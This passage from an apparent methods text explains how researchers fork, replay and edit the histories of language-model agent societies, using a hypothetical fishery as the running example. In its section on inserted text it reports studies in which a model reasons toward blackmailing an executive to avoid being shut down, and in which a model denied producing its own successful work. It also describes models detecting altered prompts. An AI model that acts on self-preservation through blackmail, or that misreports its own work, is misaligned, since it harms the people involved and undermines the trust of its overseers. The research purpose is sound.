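A researcher who runs an open-weight model on their own machine controls the weights, the instructions and the serving software, and can store all three with the checkpoint and use them again years later. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent repeated requests with the same seed at a temperature of 1 to a hosted service, and none of the four comparable replies matched. A server they controlled reproduced all 34 replies. The hosted sample is tiny, and the service may have ignored the seed. Shah also observed exact replay with a fixed seed on a local model that handled one request at a time, and notes that some leading hosted models may not accept a temperature setting.

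Using an open-weight model on someone else's server gives less control than hosting it yourself. Of the 37 suspected changes in the log-probability study, 34 affected open-weight models.

A local model is still a different model from the hosted one, so a perfectly repeatable society of Llama agents can't show how agents built on Claude manage a fishery. A practical approach is to test the checkpoint, the replay software and the warning on a local model first, where errors are easier to trace, and then repeat the main comparison with interleaved branches on the hosted model. If the warning has a similar effect in both, hidden changes at the provider are a less likely explanation for the result. If the effects differ, the cause could be the provider's hidden state or a difference in how the two models behave.

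## Changing an event, an action or a memory at the fork

So far, the only change at the fork in the fishery has been a public warning. A researcher could also force an agent to catch less, show it a false stock figure, or delete a theft from its memory. These changes help answer different questions, and some create situations that the society would never have reached by itself.

### The possible interventions

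Shah defines five operations on a single agent's run. At step *k* the agent has a state $s_k$, its full prompt including the message history. It takes an action $a_k$ and receives an observation $o_k$ from its environment. The researcher can sample the action again, force a particular action, replace the observation, edit the history, or swap the model from that step onward. The run then continues live. In SocioVerse2, Zhang and colleagues add two more operations, the event and the broadcast, for changes that reach many agents at once.

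| Intervention | Example in the fishery |
|---|---|
| Redraw a decision | Agent 4's model answers the same round-151 prompt again |
| Force an action | The software enters a catch of 5 tonnes for agent 4, whatever the model replies |
| Replace an observation | Agent 4 reads that 400 tonnes of fish remain, when there are only 300 |
| Edit the context | The software deletes agent 7's broken promise from agent 4's history |
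| Swap the model | Agent 4 runs on Claude instead of Llama from round 151 |
| External event | A storm kills a fifth of the fish |
| Broadcast | All ten agents read a warning that the stock is shrinking |

A redraw changes only the random sampling. It also redraws everything that follows agent 4's new decision, so a different outcome may have little to do with that decision.

A forced catch should match what the agent tells the others. If agent 4 announces a catch of 12 tonnes and the software enters 5, the other agents may stop believing its announcements. The researcher also has to decide how long to force the action, since after a single forced round, agent 4 can go back to its usual catch in round 152.

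In SocioVerse2, an event numerically changes part of the environment, such as by adding two transit stations to one Chicago census tract. A broadcast has a text, a channel, an audience and a duration. Both take effect before any agent observes its surroundings in that step.

If a broadcast in the fishery reaches only five of the ten agents, they may pass the warning on to the other five. The agents who missed the broadcast are then a poor control group, so the researcher still needs unchanged branches for comparison.

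### Changing the world or changing the record

A storm reduces the number of fish even if no agent ever reads about it. A false stock figure can affect the number of fish only by changing how much the agents decide to catch. Many events change both the fish stock and the agents' histories. For example, if agent 7 steals 60 tonnes at round 140 by fishing at night and the other agents find out, there are fewer fish and every agent's history includes the theft.

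A researcher who forks at round 150 can delete the theft from the histories and leave the stock depleted. Let $Y(w,h)$ be the average final stock, where *w* is 1 if the fish are missing and *h* is 1 if the histories mention the theft. Comparing these branches with unchanged ones gives

$$Y(1,1) - Y(1,0)$$

Pakhomov and Nijkamp call this a controlled direct effect, meaning the effect of what the agents read, with the world held as it was. The size of this effect may depend on the state of the world. If there were plenty of fish, the corresponding difference $Y(0,1) - Y(0,0)$ could be much smaller, because the agents would have less reason to care about the theft.

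The total effect of the theft also includes the missing fish and everything the agents did in response. Measuring it requires a fork at round 140, with the theft kept in one group of branches and prevented in the other. Invented figures show how far apart the two answers can be:

| Fork | Branch | Share of original stock left at round 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Round 150 | Theft stays in the histories | 30% |
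| Round 150 | Theft deleted from the histories | 38% |
| Round 140 | Theft takes place | 32% |
| Round 140 | Theft prevented | 52% |

Here the record of the theft lowers the final stock by 8 percentage points, and the theft as a whole lowers it by 20. The other 12 points may reflect quarrels or revenge overfishing between rounds 140 and 150 as well as the missing fish, because deleting the record at round 150 does not undo what the agents have already done. The branches from round 150 also share the same ten rounds after the theft, whereas each branch from round 140 produces its own version of those rounds.

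Deleting the record also leaves the agents with sixty tonnes of missing fish and nothing in their histories to explain the loss. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe such a combination as "off-support", which means that the society might never reach it in an ordinary run. The agents might suspect a disease or accuse an innocent agent, and the 8 points would then include that reaction.

The researcher could instead replace the theft with a storm that killed the same amount of fish. The histories would again explain the size of the stock, and the comparison would show how much it matters that somebody was to blame. Here too, the researcher would have to change every later message that mentions the theft.

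A deletion has to remove every trace of the event. If one agent still has the theft in its history, that agent may mention it in round 152, and every other agent will read about it again. In a design like the 2023 town, the agents may also have stored reflections such as "agent 7 cannot be trusted", which remain after the original observation is deleted. Encrypted reasoning from a hosted model may also still contain references to the theft.

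The opposite edit corrects errors in the world before the agents continue. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a test in which coding agents fix a series of bugs in the same program. Agents fixed 58.9 percent of the bugs when each stage began with correct fixes for the earlier bugs, but 36.5 percent when they had to build on the code left by the earlier stages.

Forced actions also have direct and total effects. Suppose the software lowers agent 4's catch by 10 tonnes in round 151. More fish survive to breed, but the other agents may also copy agent 4's restraint or take the extra fish. A live branch measures the total effect. To estimate only the direct, biological effect, the researcher can rerun the environment without calling the model, using the lower catch and the parent's recorded catches for everything else. Separating the effects of individual decisions within a live branch would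 require coupling the random draws, which Shah leaves for future work.

### Four kinds of history edit

Pakhomov and Nijkamp divide history edits into four kinds. Suppose agent 4 told the others at round 130 that 500 tonnes of fish remained, when there were only 300.

| Edit | Their term | Example in the fishery |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired | Healed history | The software corrects 500 to 300 in the histories |
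| Re-attributed | Provenance swap | The false figure stays, but agent 4's history attributes it to agent 6 |
| Length-matched | Placebo or length-matched synthetic history | Harmless messages of the same total length replace the old discussions |
| Injected | Counterfactual injection | The software adds a false figure to a history that had none |

A repair shows how much the error matters to agents who read about it, but it does not restore the fish they caught because of it. An injection tests the same kind of error by adding it to a history where it did not occur, which lets the researcher control its size and timing. The researcher can also inject a faulty summary of earlier rounds.

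Re-attribution tests whether an agent treats its own words differently from other people's. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues, who took wrong claims from a model's reasoning and presented them, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. Rates of explicit correction rose by 23 to 93 percentage points. The experiment used single claims in short mathematics and logic problems, so the effect may be quite different in size in a long social history. Still, a researcher who moves a statement from one speaker to another may change the agent's behaviour without changing the information.

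Removing 100 rounds of quarrels makes a prompt shorter as well as friendlier, and either change could affect the next decision. The length-matched edit avoids this problem, which affects many deletions, by replacing the quarrels with equally long, harmless conversation.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp have designed an experiment that would separate these effects but have not run it. It restores the same state under eight histories. Comparing a short history with a long, error-free one would measure the effect of length. Comparing repaired errors with the agent's original errors would measure the effect of content, and attributing identical text to the agent or to a predecessor would measure the effect of the source. The three effects could not necessarily be added together, because each comparison uses different text. With 288 saved states and three repetitions of each history, they expect to detect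 differences of about 8 to 10 percentage points.

### Replacing the memory of defection

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how an agent's visible history affects cooperation. They used seven open models and four games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Traveler's Dilemma, a Public Goods Game and a Trust Game. In each game everyone earns more if all cooperate than if all defect, but a player can make a quick gain by defecting. Two or three copies of the same model played one another for up to 500 rounds. Their prompt put the chance of another round at 99 percent and included an instruction to reason before choosing.

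The researchers varied how many past rounds the players could read, from none to 80, and ran each setting three times. They counted 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game in which longer histories reduced cooperation. The size of the decline varied greatly. When the visible history grew from two rounds to 80, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell from 92.1 to 20.6 percent, while Mistral-7B's rate in the Trust Game, also one of the 18, fell only from 37.8 to 34.8 percent. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed above 90 percent for every history of at least two rounds.

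A longer history contains more text and usually more defections, so either could be responsible. To separate them, Liu and colleagues kept the visible history at 80 rounds in the Trust Game and replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds in which both players cooperated. Only the latest two rounds were real. They tested five models this way. The table compares the results with the ordinary 80-round history and with a history that simply stops after two rounds:

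| Model | 80 real rounds | 2 real rounds only | 78 invented and 2 real rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9% | 50.8% | 97.4% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2.2% | 45.0% | 87.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5% | 51.2% | 84.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8% | 37.8% | 45.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4% | 28.7% | 36.3% |

The prompts in the first and last columns contain the same number of rounds, so the difference in results must depend on what the history contains. The middle column suggests that, for the two Llama models, hiding the old rounds accounts for about half of the improvement and adding invented cooperation accounts for the rest. For GPT-OSS-20B, hiding the old rounds accounts for about 25 of the 33 percentage points. This split is approximate because a two-round prompt is also much shorter.

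Invented cooperation had much less effect when more of the real history remained. With 40 invented rounds followed by 40 real ones, Gemma and Llama 4 Scout cooperated less than 12 percent of the time. The real rounds always came last, so the test cannot show whether the models responded to the number of defections or to how recent they were.

A variant in the Traveler's Dilemma included defections among the 78 invented rounds, in proportions that followed the players' real behaviour. Some models were much more sensitive to these defections than others. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 41.8 percent of the time after purely cooperative invented rounds and 3.1 percent after the mixture, while Mistral's rate fell from 52.4 to 28.8 percent. Gemma still cooperated 94.5 percent of the time after the mixture, compared with 35.3 percent after its ordinary history, and the two Llama models almost always cooperated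 in both versions.

Liu and colleagues also had an agent that could read two rounds of history play the Trust Game against one that could read 80. The two agents took part in the same events but read different amounts of the history. In all five models tested, the agent with the shorter history cooperated more, by 10 to 28 percentage points. That agent was always player 1, and the game's payoffs differ between the two players, so the role may have contributed to the gap.

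In another test they changed the model instead of its memory. They trained Mistral on 1,751 pieces of Public Goods Game reasoning that looked ahead to future rounds. With 80 visible rounds, its cooperation rate rose by 15 to 79 points across the four games. They selected the training texts for their style of reasoning, not for the final choice, but 98 percent of the texts that passed ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned to cooperate whatever the reasoning.

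The memory-replacement test is a history substitution, not a full fork. Liu and colleagues started new games instead of restoring a parent run in which cooperation had collapsed. In every round, they rebuilt the prompt with 78 cooperative rounds before the latest two real ones. A defection therefore dropped out of the prompt after two rounds, however often the players defected. The high cooperation rates show how agents behave when the software keeps removing earlier defections from their prompts.

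With a fork, the researcher would restore a collapsed game at round 150, replace 78 of the 80 visible rounds once and then leave the history alone. By round 190, 42 of the 80 visible rounds would be real. Those rounds would support further cooperation if the agents had cooperated in the meantime, but the old pattern might return if they had defected. The published test cannot show which would happen, and in some settings its results varied widely across the three repeats.

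The payoffs in each round of these games don't depend on earlier rounds, so an invented history contradicts only the agents' real choices. In the fishery, by contrast, an invented history of 78 rounds of restraint would be hard to reconcile with a nearly empty lake.

### Text the agent would not have written

Forcing an action or editing a memory often means adding text to an agent's history as if the agent had written it. If the model would never have written that text, its response may be weak evidence of how it behaves after text it wrote itself.

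*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with single models that write out their reasoning. It calls an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced the new text from what came before, and off-policy if not. In one scenario, the model plays a company's email assistant and learns from the emails that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The researchers took reasoning that led to blackmail, inserted a sentence that might discourage blackmail, such as an expression of doubt or an ethical concern, and let the model continue. They ran a similar test with whistleblowing.

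The inserted sentences were of four kinds: handwritten, taken from other models, taken from the same model's reasoning in a different run, and on-policy. To get the on-policy sentences, the researchers had the model continue from the chosen point many times and kept the continuations that expressed the intended meaning. The table shows how often each kind of sentence had no effect on the text right after it, and how often the model changed its plan in that text. In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence but kept its plan.

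| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: new plan | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: new plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Same model, different run | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

In the blackmail scenario, resampled sentences changed the immediate plan only slightly more often than handwritten ones, but the difference in final behaviour was much larger. The three kinds of off-policy sentence mostly had effects close to zero, while resampled sentences reduced blackmail by up to 100 percent for some targets. This is likely because the models often went back to their original plan after a sentence that did not fit. Sentences from the same model's other runs did no better than handwritten ones, so the effect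 seems to depend on how well a sentence fits its context, not on who wrote it.

A deleted idea can also come back. Macar and colleagues found that when they removed an idea from a model's reasoning, the model often repeated it later. Statements about self-preservation disappeared for good after about one to four attempts, but statements of a plan were harder to remove. Similarly, an agent in the fishery might work out that agent 7 stole the fish even after the software deletes every mention of the theft.

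The same method works for forced actions. To make agent 4 catch 5 tonnes, the researcher can sample replies to its round-151 prompt until the agent chooses that catch, then use the whole reply. If the model makes that choice with probability *p*, this takes an average of $1/p$ attempts, or 50 when *p* is 2 percent. If the agent never makes that choice, the researcher has to write a reply by hand, and the result describes a situation that the agent is unlikely to bring about. A sampled reply may also contain a promise or a threat that the researcher did not intend to test, so using several different replies is better than using one.

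Text from outside the agent is less of a problem. The researcher always writes the storm report or the public warning, so no agent has reason to expect it in its own style. A forced message from agent 4 is also outside text for the other nine agents, although they may notice if it doesn't sound like agent 4.

Some newer models can detect changes to their earlier words. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models harmless questions, such as whether they preferred independent or blockbuster games. They kept the questions that a model answered the same way across seven wordings, then inserted text that argued for the other answer. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified the inserted text as foreign in 9 to 35 percent of cases, depending on where it appeared, and never labelled its own text as foreign. With more explicit questioning,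 it identified 95 percent of the changes to its reasoning.

An agent's ability to detect altered memories matters less in a society, where normally nobody asks it whether its memories are genuine. In a similar test in *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), the prompt gives a 50 percent chance that text was inserted and lists signs to look for, hints that a forked agent would not receive.

More importantly, a model can reject inserted text without saying so. When Wang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 an invented earlier answer, the model returned to its usual preference in 28 percent of cases without identifying the answer as foreign. A mismatch in style mainly affected whether models identified the text as foreign. All eight models analysed resisted more often when the text opposed their usual preference than when it agreed with it. An agent that goes back to overfishing after one forced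 round of restraint may therefore be showing its usual preference.

Even an unedited history can look foreign to a model after a restore. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, the software that reloaded saved conversations added hidden formatting tags to messages written by GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 cited these tags when judging who had written the messages, and removing them substantially changed the results. The models' answers were unreliable in other ways too. Some models were more likely to claim work as their own if it was successful, and Claude Opus 4.6 denied producing most of its own successful coding runs.

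Two extra groups of branches can reveal such problems. In one, the researcher passes the original history through the editing software without changing a word. In the other, the researcher replaces what agent 4 said in round 150 with a handwritten paraphrase of about the same length. If either group ends with an average fish stock that differs from the unchanged branches' by more than chance would explain, the way the researcher edits histories is affecting the result.

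## Resampling one history to find when its outcome was settled

Researchers can force a catch or edit a memory to test a cause they already suspect. If they don't suspect one, they can restart the parent run many times from each of several checkpoints, without changing anything, and plot how often the branches from each checkpoint reach the parent's outcome. If the curve rises steeply between two checkpoints, something that happened between them in the parent run made that outcome much more likely.

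### From 7 collapses in 20 to 16

Suppose the fishery's parent run ended badly. Its fish stock fell below a tenth of the original size at round 190, and any such fall by round 200 counts as a collapse. The researcher starts 20 unchanged branches from round 100 and another 20 from round 150:

| Fork point | Branches that collapse | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 100 | 7 of 20 | 0.35 | 0.18 to 0.57 |
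| Round 150 | 16 of 20 | 0.80 | 0.58 to 0.92 |

The Wilson interval is a range of true probabilities that fit the count reasonably well. For a share $\hat p$ of *n* branches it runs between

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with *z* = 1.96 for 95 percent. If the chance of collapse had been the same at both rounds, a gap this large would appear only about 1 percent of the time. Collapse therefore almost certainly became more likely between rounds 100 and 150. It was still not settled at round 150, since four branches escaped it.

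It would be a mistake to conclude that these agents generally become more prone to collapse after round 100. Let $q_t$ be the chance of collapse from the parent's state at round *t*. Averaged over every way in which rounds 101 to 150 could have gone, the chance at round 150 is the same as it was at round 100:

$$E[q_{150} \mid \text{state at round } 100] = q_{100}$$

Some continuations from round 100 are doing well by round 150, and others are doing badly. The rise from 35 to 80 percent is specific to this parent run, and the researcher can search its log for what happened in those 50 rounds.

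*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports such curves for single agents that repair software. The curves plot the chance of success, so they fall where the fishery's rises. For each failed run, the researchers restarted the agent eight times from every fifth step up to step 50 and from every tenth step after that. Where the success rate fell by at least 25 percentage points between two checkpoints, they tested the steps in between. They then raised the number of restarts to 32 on each side of the largest drop. Each curve took 331 restarts on average.

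They completed curves of the chance of success for 47 failed runs by the stronger of their two agents. In 17 of these runs, a single drop made up at least half of the total loss. In the other 30, the chance of success fell over several steps. The largest drop came early, typically 28 percent of the way through the run. In 35 runs it came no later than the agent's first change to the code, while the agent was still mostly reading. In one run, the agent searched for a file at step 6 and then focused on the wrong part of the program. It succeeded in 9 of 32 restarts from just before that step and in none of 32 from just after it.

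The exact step is hard to identify even with this many restarts. When Shen and colleagues simulated their own procedure on the measured curves, it found the right step 28 percent of the time and came within three steps 47 percent of the time. They put more trust in the "point of no return", the earliest step after which they could be 95 percent confident that the chance of success stayed below 15 percent. With 24 restarts from a step, that level of confidence requires all 24 to fail.

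A deadline also shapes these curves. Each restarted agent had only what remained of its original 100 steps, and 31 percent of the restarts ran out of steps. When Shen and colleagues gave ten of the runs the full 100 steps at every restart, the largest drop moved by more than three steps in four of them. The fishery also has a deadline, and a branch from round 195 has only five rounds left in which to collapse.

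### Redrawing one decision redraws the rest

Redrawing a decision also affects everything that follows, so it can make an unimportant decision look decisive. Suppose agent 4 sends a harmless greeting at round 100, and agent 7 has a 30 percent chance of breaking the quota at round 140. The stock collapses if agent 7 breaks the quota and survives otherwise. In the parent run, agent 7 broke the quota.

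| Decision redrawn | Branches that collapse | Change from the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 4's greeting, round 100 | 30% | −70 points |
| Agent 7's choice, round 140 | 30% | −70 points |
| Any catch in round 141 | 100% | 0 |

The greeting appears to matter as much as the broken quota, because every branch from round 100 gives agent 7 another chance to keep its word. Causal Agent Replay, which Shah proposes for single agents, handles this by attributing the outcome to the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Here the rule correctly selects round 140. Comparing neighbouring points on the curve, as Shen and colleagues do, gives the same answer, since the chance of collapse stays at 30 percent until agent 7 acts and then rises to 100 percent.

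The two approaches can disagree when an outcome becomes likely gradually. In the first example, most of the increase in the probability of collapse came before round 150, but redrawing from round 150 still prevented collapse in 4 of 20 branches, so the latest-step rule would place the cause after that round. The rule's result also depends on the number of branches, because a larger sample can reveal a small chance of avoiding collapse at a later step. The rule finds the last step at which a fresh draw could clearly have prevented collapse, which may come long after the decision that most increased its probability.

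### Two decisions that fail only together

Now suppose the stock collapses only if agents 4 and 7 both break the quota. Each does so 30 percent of the time, independently of the other, and in the parent run both did. If the researcher redraws only agent 4's decision and keeps agent 7's, the chance of collapse falls from 100 to 30 percent, a drop of 70 percentage points. Redrawing only agent 7's decision has the same effect. The two effects add up to 140 points, more than the original 100 percent chance of collapse.

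The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, avoids this double counting. The researcher starts with both decisions redrawn, when collapse has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Fixing one decision as it was in the parent raises the probability to 0.30, and fixing the other raises it to 1. Whichever decision comes first gets 0.21 of the blame and the second gets 0.70, so the researcher averages over both orders:

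$$\phi = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(0.30 - 0.09) + (1 - 0.30)\right] = 0.455$$

The two shares add up to 0.91, exactly the difference between certain collapse and the original 9 percent.

Shah tested the software on an artificial problem with this structure and the same total of 0.91. The software assigned shares of 0.44 and 0.45 to the two responsible steps and about zero to a third, irrelevant step, which shows that the calculation works when the answer is known. Shah validated the method only on synthetic cases, so there is no evidence yet of how accurately it divides blame among the decisions of real language-model agents.

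The method would be harder to apply to a society for two reasons. Ten agents acting over 200 rounds make 2,000 decisions, too many to test in every combination, so the software has to sample a few orders at random. Some combinations also make little sense. If the researcher redraws agent 4's insult but keeps agent 7's angry reply, agent 7 is responding to a message that is no longer in the history.

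### Who made the task fail?

When a team of agents gives a wrong answer, its developers need to know which step settled the outcome. The best-known dataset for this problem, Who&When, appeared in 2025. Human annotators read logs of failed runs and marked the responsible agent and the "decisive" step, where a correct action would have led to success. They did not test these judgments by rerunning the system with the step corrected.

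Language models do poorly at reproducing these labels. Shah gives a best accuracy of about 14 percent for naming the step. Part of the trouble lies in the labels, as Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, found when they reviewed 29 of the runs and judged 14 labels uncertain. Nine of the 14 runs contained several separate attempts at the task, each with its own errors. In five, two agents had misunderstood each other, and in seven the reviewers saw no clear error at the marked step. (Some runs had more than one of these problems.)

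*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in 26 of the dataset's 58 hand-made runs, the model provider's content filter rejected a request and the run crashed. The experiment script then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The labels assign the failure to the coordinating agent in 4 of the 25 runs that ended this way and to another agent in the other 21.

DoVer, a system by Ma and colleagues, tests a suspected mistake by trying to correct it. A language model splits the log into separate attempts, names a likely mistake in each, and rewrites the coordinating agent's plan or instruction at that point. The software then resumes the run from a checkpoint three times. On the Who&When tasks, 17.6 percent of the resumed runs succeeded, compared with 27.5 percent on an easier set of general questions and 49 percent on mathematics problems with a different agent system.

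DoVer counts a suspicion as confirmed if at least two of the three runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents follow the new instruction and still make little progress. On the two groups of Who&When tasks, 58 and 67 percent of the tests were inconclusive, often because the agents could not carry out the new instruction. In one case, the system told a web-browsing agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool for that.

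Ma and colleagues compare the resumed runs with the original failure, not with unchanged branches from the same checkpoint. Some of the runs might have succeeded on a second attempt without any new instruction. In ReplayRCA, Canale and Soulis correct for this by comparing against plain restarts, which keep the agent's original action. They selected 62 failures that plain restarts rarely fixed, with an average success rate of 3.5 percent. The best of 13 models raised that rate by 51.3 percentage points by choosing one replacement action. Five of the failures were not fixed by any model.

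*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) had a language model propose three corrections for each step of a single agent's failed run, and counted the step as responsible if any of them turned failure into success. The researchers repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7 percent. For programming tasks, they ran the corrected code and repaired 201 of 488 failures. For web-browsing tasks, a language model only predicted whether the correction would have worked. When the researchers checked samples of these predicted repairs by hand, 91 percent were right on one set of tasks and 86 percent on the other. The model that proposed corrections could see the right answer, although the researchers instructed it not to use the answer. Without the answer, the repair rate on one browsing test fell by 21 percentage points.

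A successful repair shows a point where intervening was enough to save the run, but the run may have gone wrong at a different point. A good instruction late in a task can correct for an agent's early mistake, and several repairs can each save the same run. In the fishery, closing the lake at round 185 might prevent a collapse that began with a broken promise at round 120.

*Who&When Pro* (2026) works in the opposite direction, replaying the beginning of a successful run exactly, inserting an error, and letting the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), which trains a model on this data, the benchmark keeps only errors that turn success into failure. It contains 12,326 failed runs from 26 existing benchmarks, each with a known cause. But if an agent would have failed 30 percent of the time from that point anyway, some harmless insertions would appear to cause failure unless somebody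 repeated the run both with and without the error.

Inserted errors can leave other traces. In one part of the benchmark, agents playing a text game wrote no reasoning after the faulty step. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that choosing the last step with reasoning identified the error 99.7 percent of the time. A model could therefore score almost perfectly on that part without understanding the failure.

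Shen and colleagues compared their measured curves with judgments made from transcripts. They gave the 47 failed runs and ten successful ones to four language models and asked each model to name the first mistake or say there was none. A human annotator did the same for 30 of the failures and the ten successes. The researchers then measured the chance of success just before and just after many of the named steps, with at least 16 restarts on each side.

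| Judge | Successful runs in which it found a mistake | Measured labels where the chance of success did not drop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8 of 10 | 30 of 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8 of 10 | 30 of 46 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 of 10 | 21 of 36 |
| OpenAI o3 | 3 of 10 | 26 of 34 |
| Human annotator | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Across the four models, 66 percent of the labels pointed to steps with no measurable drop. Only 7 of their 188 answers on failed runs named the step with the largest drop. Uncertainty in the curves explains some of this mismatch, since 16 restarts on each side can easily miss a drop of 10 points and the position of the largest drop is uncertain. But the judges also disagreed with one another. The two most similar models, apart from the nearly identical GPT-6 pair, chose the same answer in 21 of 57 runs.

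A more practical test is whether this information improves the agent's success rate. Shen and colleagues searched each of the 47 failed runs for a point where starting over would be better than continuing, and found one in 30. They then restarted each of those 30 tasks eight times, giving the agent only as many steps as it had left at that point. It succeeded 39 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 26 percent if it had continued. They calculated that restarting wherever a model flagged a mistake would have lowered the success rate by 3 to 8 percentage points, partly because the newest models flagged mistakes in runs that were going well.

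Researchers use all these methods to find out why a task failed, and a program can check whether it did. A society may have no such test, so the researcher has to define the outcome before looking at the branches, as with the fishery example's threshold of a tenth of the original stock.

### Bacteria restarted from the freezer

Biologists have resampled the history of a living population. Richard Lenski's long-term experiment follows 12 populations of *E. coli*, all descended from nearly identical ancestors. The researchers regularly freeze samples that they can later revive, so the samples serve as checkpoints. After more than 30,000 generations, bacteria in one population began to feed on citrate, a substance in their growth medium that *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present.

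Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) restarted that population from different points in its past. If the new ability had needed just one very rare mutation, the original bacteria should have been as likely to acquire it as their descendants. No citrate-eating mutants appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from 60 bacteria of the first 15,000 generations (counts reprinted in The Panda's Thumb's *Historical contingency in the evolution of E. coli*, 2008). Bacteria from later generations were significantly more likely to produce them. Blount and colleagues concluded that by generation 20,000 some earlier mutation had raised the odds, more than 10,000 generations before anyone could see the result.

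This finding, like a resampling curve, applies to the population that the researchers restarted. In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, Minnich and Hovde object that Lenski's strain lacks a working copy of a key gene. They think all 12 populations would probably have evolved the ability to use citrate quickly if he had started with another common strain. Similarly, a fishery run by a different language model might fail even without the broken promise that doomed this one.

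A second replay, reported in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype* (Turner, Blount and Lenski, 2015), tested why bacteria that could not eat citrate died out between generations 43,500 and 44,000. They had survived alongside the new citrate eaters for over 10,000 generations, and the researchers suspected that the citrate eaters had evolved into superior competitors. The researchers revived samples from generations 40,000 and 43,500 and grew 20 new populations from each for 500 generations. They expected the extinction to recur in most of the later group, but it recurred in none of the 40 populations. The lost type could also re-establish itself when added to samples from after the extinction.

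Turner and colleagues concluded that a rare accident, probably some disturbance of the experimental conditions, had killed the bacteria. Seeing no extinctions in 20 replays is still compatible with a true extinction probability of up to 16 percent, but the bacteria's successful reinvasion is further evidence against the original explanation. If a simulated society collapses but none of 20 branches started shortly before the collapse do, a researcher should likewise consider an accident. The parent run may have received a provider error that the branches did not, or the checkpoint may have omitted part of the society's state.

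### Estimating the chance of a rare collapse

Forking can also help estimate how often a rare outcome happens from the start. If a fishery collapses in one of every 200 runs on average, there is about a 61 percent chance that 100 full runs will contain no collapse. Splitting concentrates the computation on runs that are already in danger of collapse. *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) dates the method to the 1950s.

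The researcher sets warning levels, for example 60 and 30 percent of the original fish stock, with collapse at 10 percent. The first time a run falls below a warning level, the software saves a checkpoint and starts several branches from it:

1. Of 100 independent histories, 20 fall below the 60 percent level, a share of 0.2.
2. Five branches from each of the 20 make 100 branches, of which 25 fall below the 30 percent level, a share of 0.25.
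3. Four branches from each of the 25 make another 100, of which 10 collapse, a share of 0.1.

Multiplying the shares gives the estimated chance of collapse from round zero:

$$0.2 \times 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.005$$

Dividing the 10 collapses by 100 × 5 × 4 = 2,000 gives the same result. *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (2016) uses this form to prove that the estimate is unbiased, which means that it would be right on average if the researcher repeated the whole procedure many times. The runs may reach a warning level in very different states, some with the agents cooperating and others with them quarrelling. This causes no bias as long as the researcher meets several conditions:

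- The first runs start from round zero and are independent of one another. Starting from a run chosen because it collapsed would give the wrong answer.
- Every collapsing run passes all the warning levels on the way. A run that falls below several in one round counts as having reached each of them.
- Every run that reaches a level gets the same number of branches, fixed in advance. Forking only the runs that look interesting would distort the shares.
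- The restored states are complete, and the branches draw fresh, independent random numbers. Each branch then has the same chances as the run it came from.
- The model, the rules and the final round stay the same throughout. A branch from round 120 has 80 rounds left, not 200.

Other versions of splitting choose the levels as they run. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues proved in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (2015) that their version is unbiased whatever measure of danger the researcher uses. The proof covers Markov chains, processes in which the present state contains everything that affects the future. A language-model society is a Markov chain only if its state includes the agents' memories and unread messages as well as the fish.

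An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one experiment. If each of the three shares came from an independent sample of 100, the standard error would be about 40 percent of the estimate, or roughly 0.005 ± 0.002. Running 300 full histories instead would give a standard error of about 81 percent. The advantage of splitting may be smaller than this comparison suggests, because branches with a common ancestor tend to end alike. If all ten collapses descend from one of the 100 original runs, the researcher has seen little more than one route to collapse.

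The choice of warning levels matters for the same reason. The 60 percent level picks out the runs in danger when collapse usually follows a slow decline in the stock. If collapse usually follows a sudden quarrel while fish are still plentiful, most of the branches go to runs that are no more likely to collapse than the others, and a measure of broken promises would probably be a better warning.

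## How interacting agents turn small differences into different histories

Suppose that in round 151 of the fishery, agent 4 writes "I will catch less" in one branch and "I will catch a little less" in another, though neither branch was changed. The other nine agents read the message and reply, and by round 155 the two conversations share no sentences. The fish stock at round 200 may or may not differ.

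Sensitivity is how readily a small difference grows. Path dependence is the lasting influence of early events on the outcome a society reaches. A society can have one without the other. For example, if the agents word their arguments differently in every run but always agree on the same quota by round 50, the society is sensitive in its details but not path dependent.

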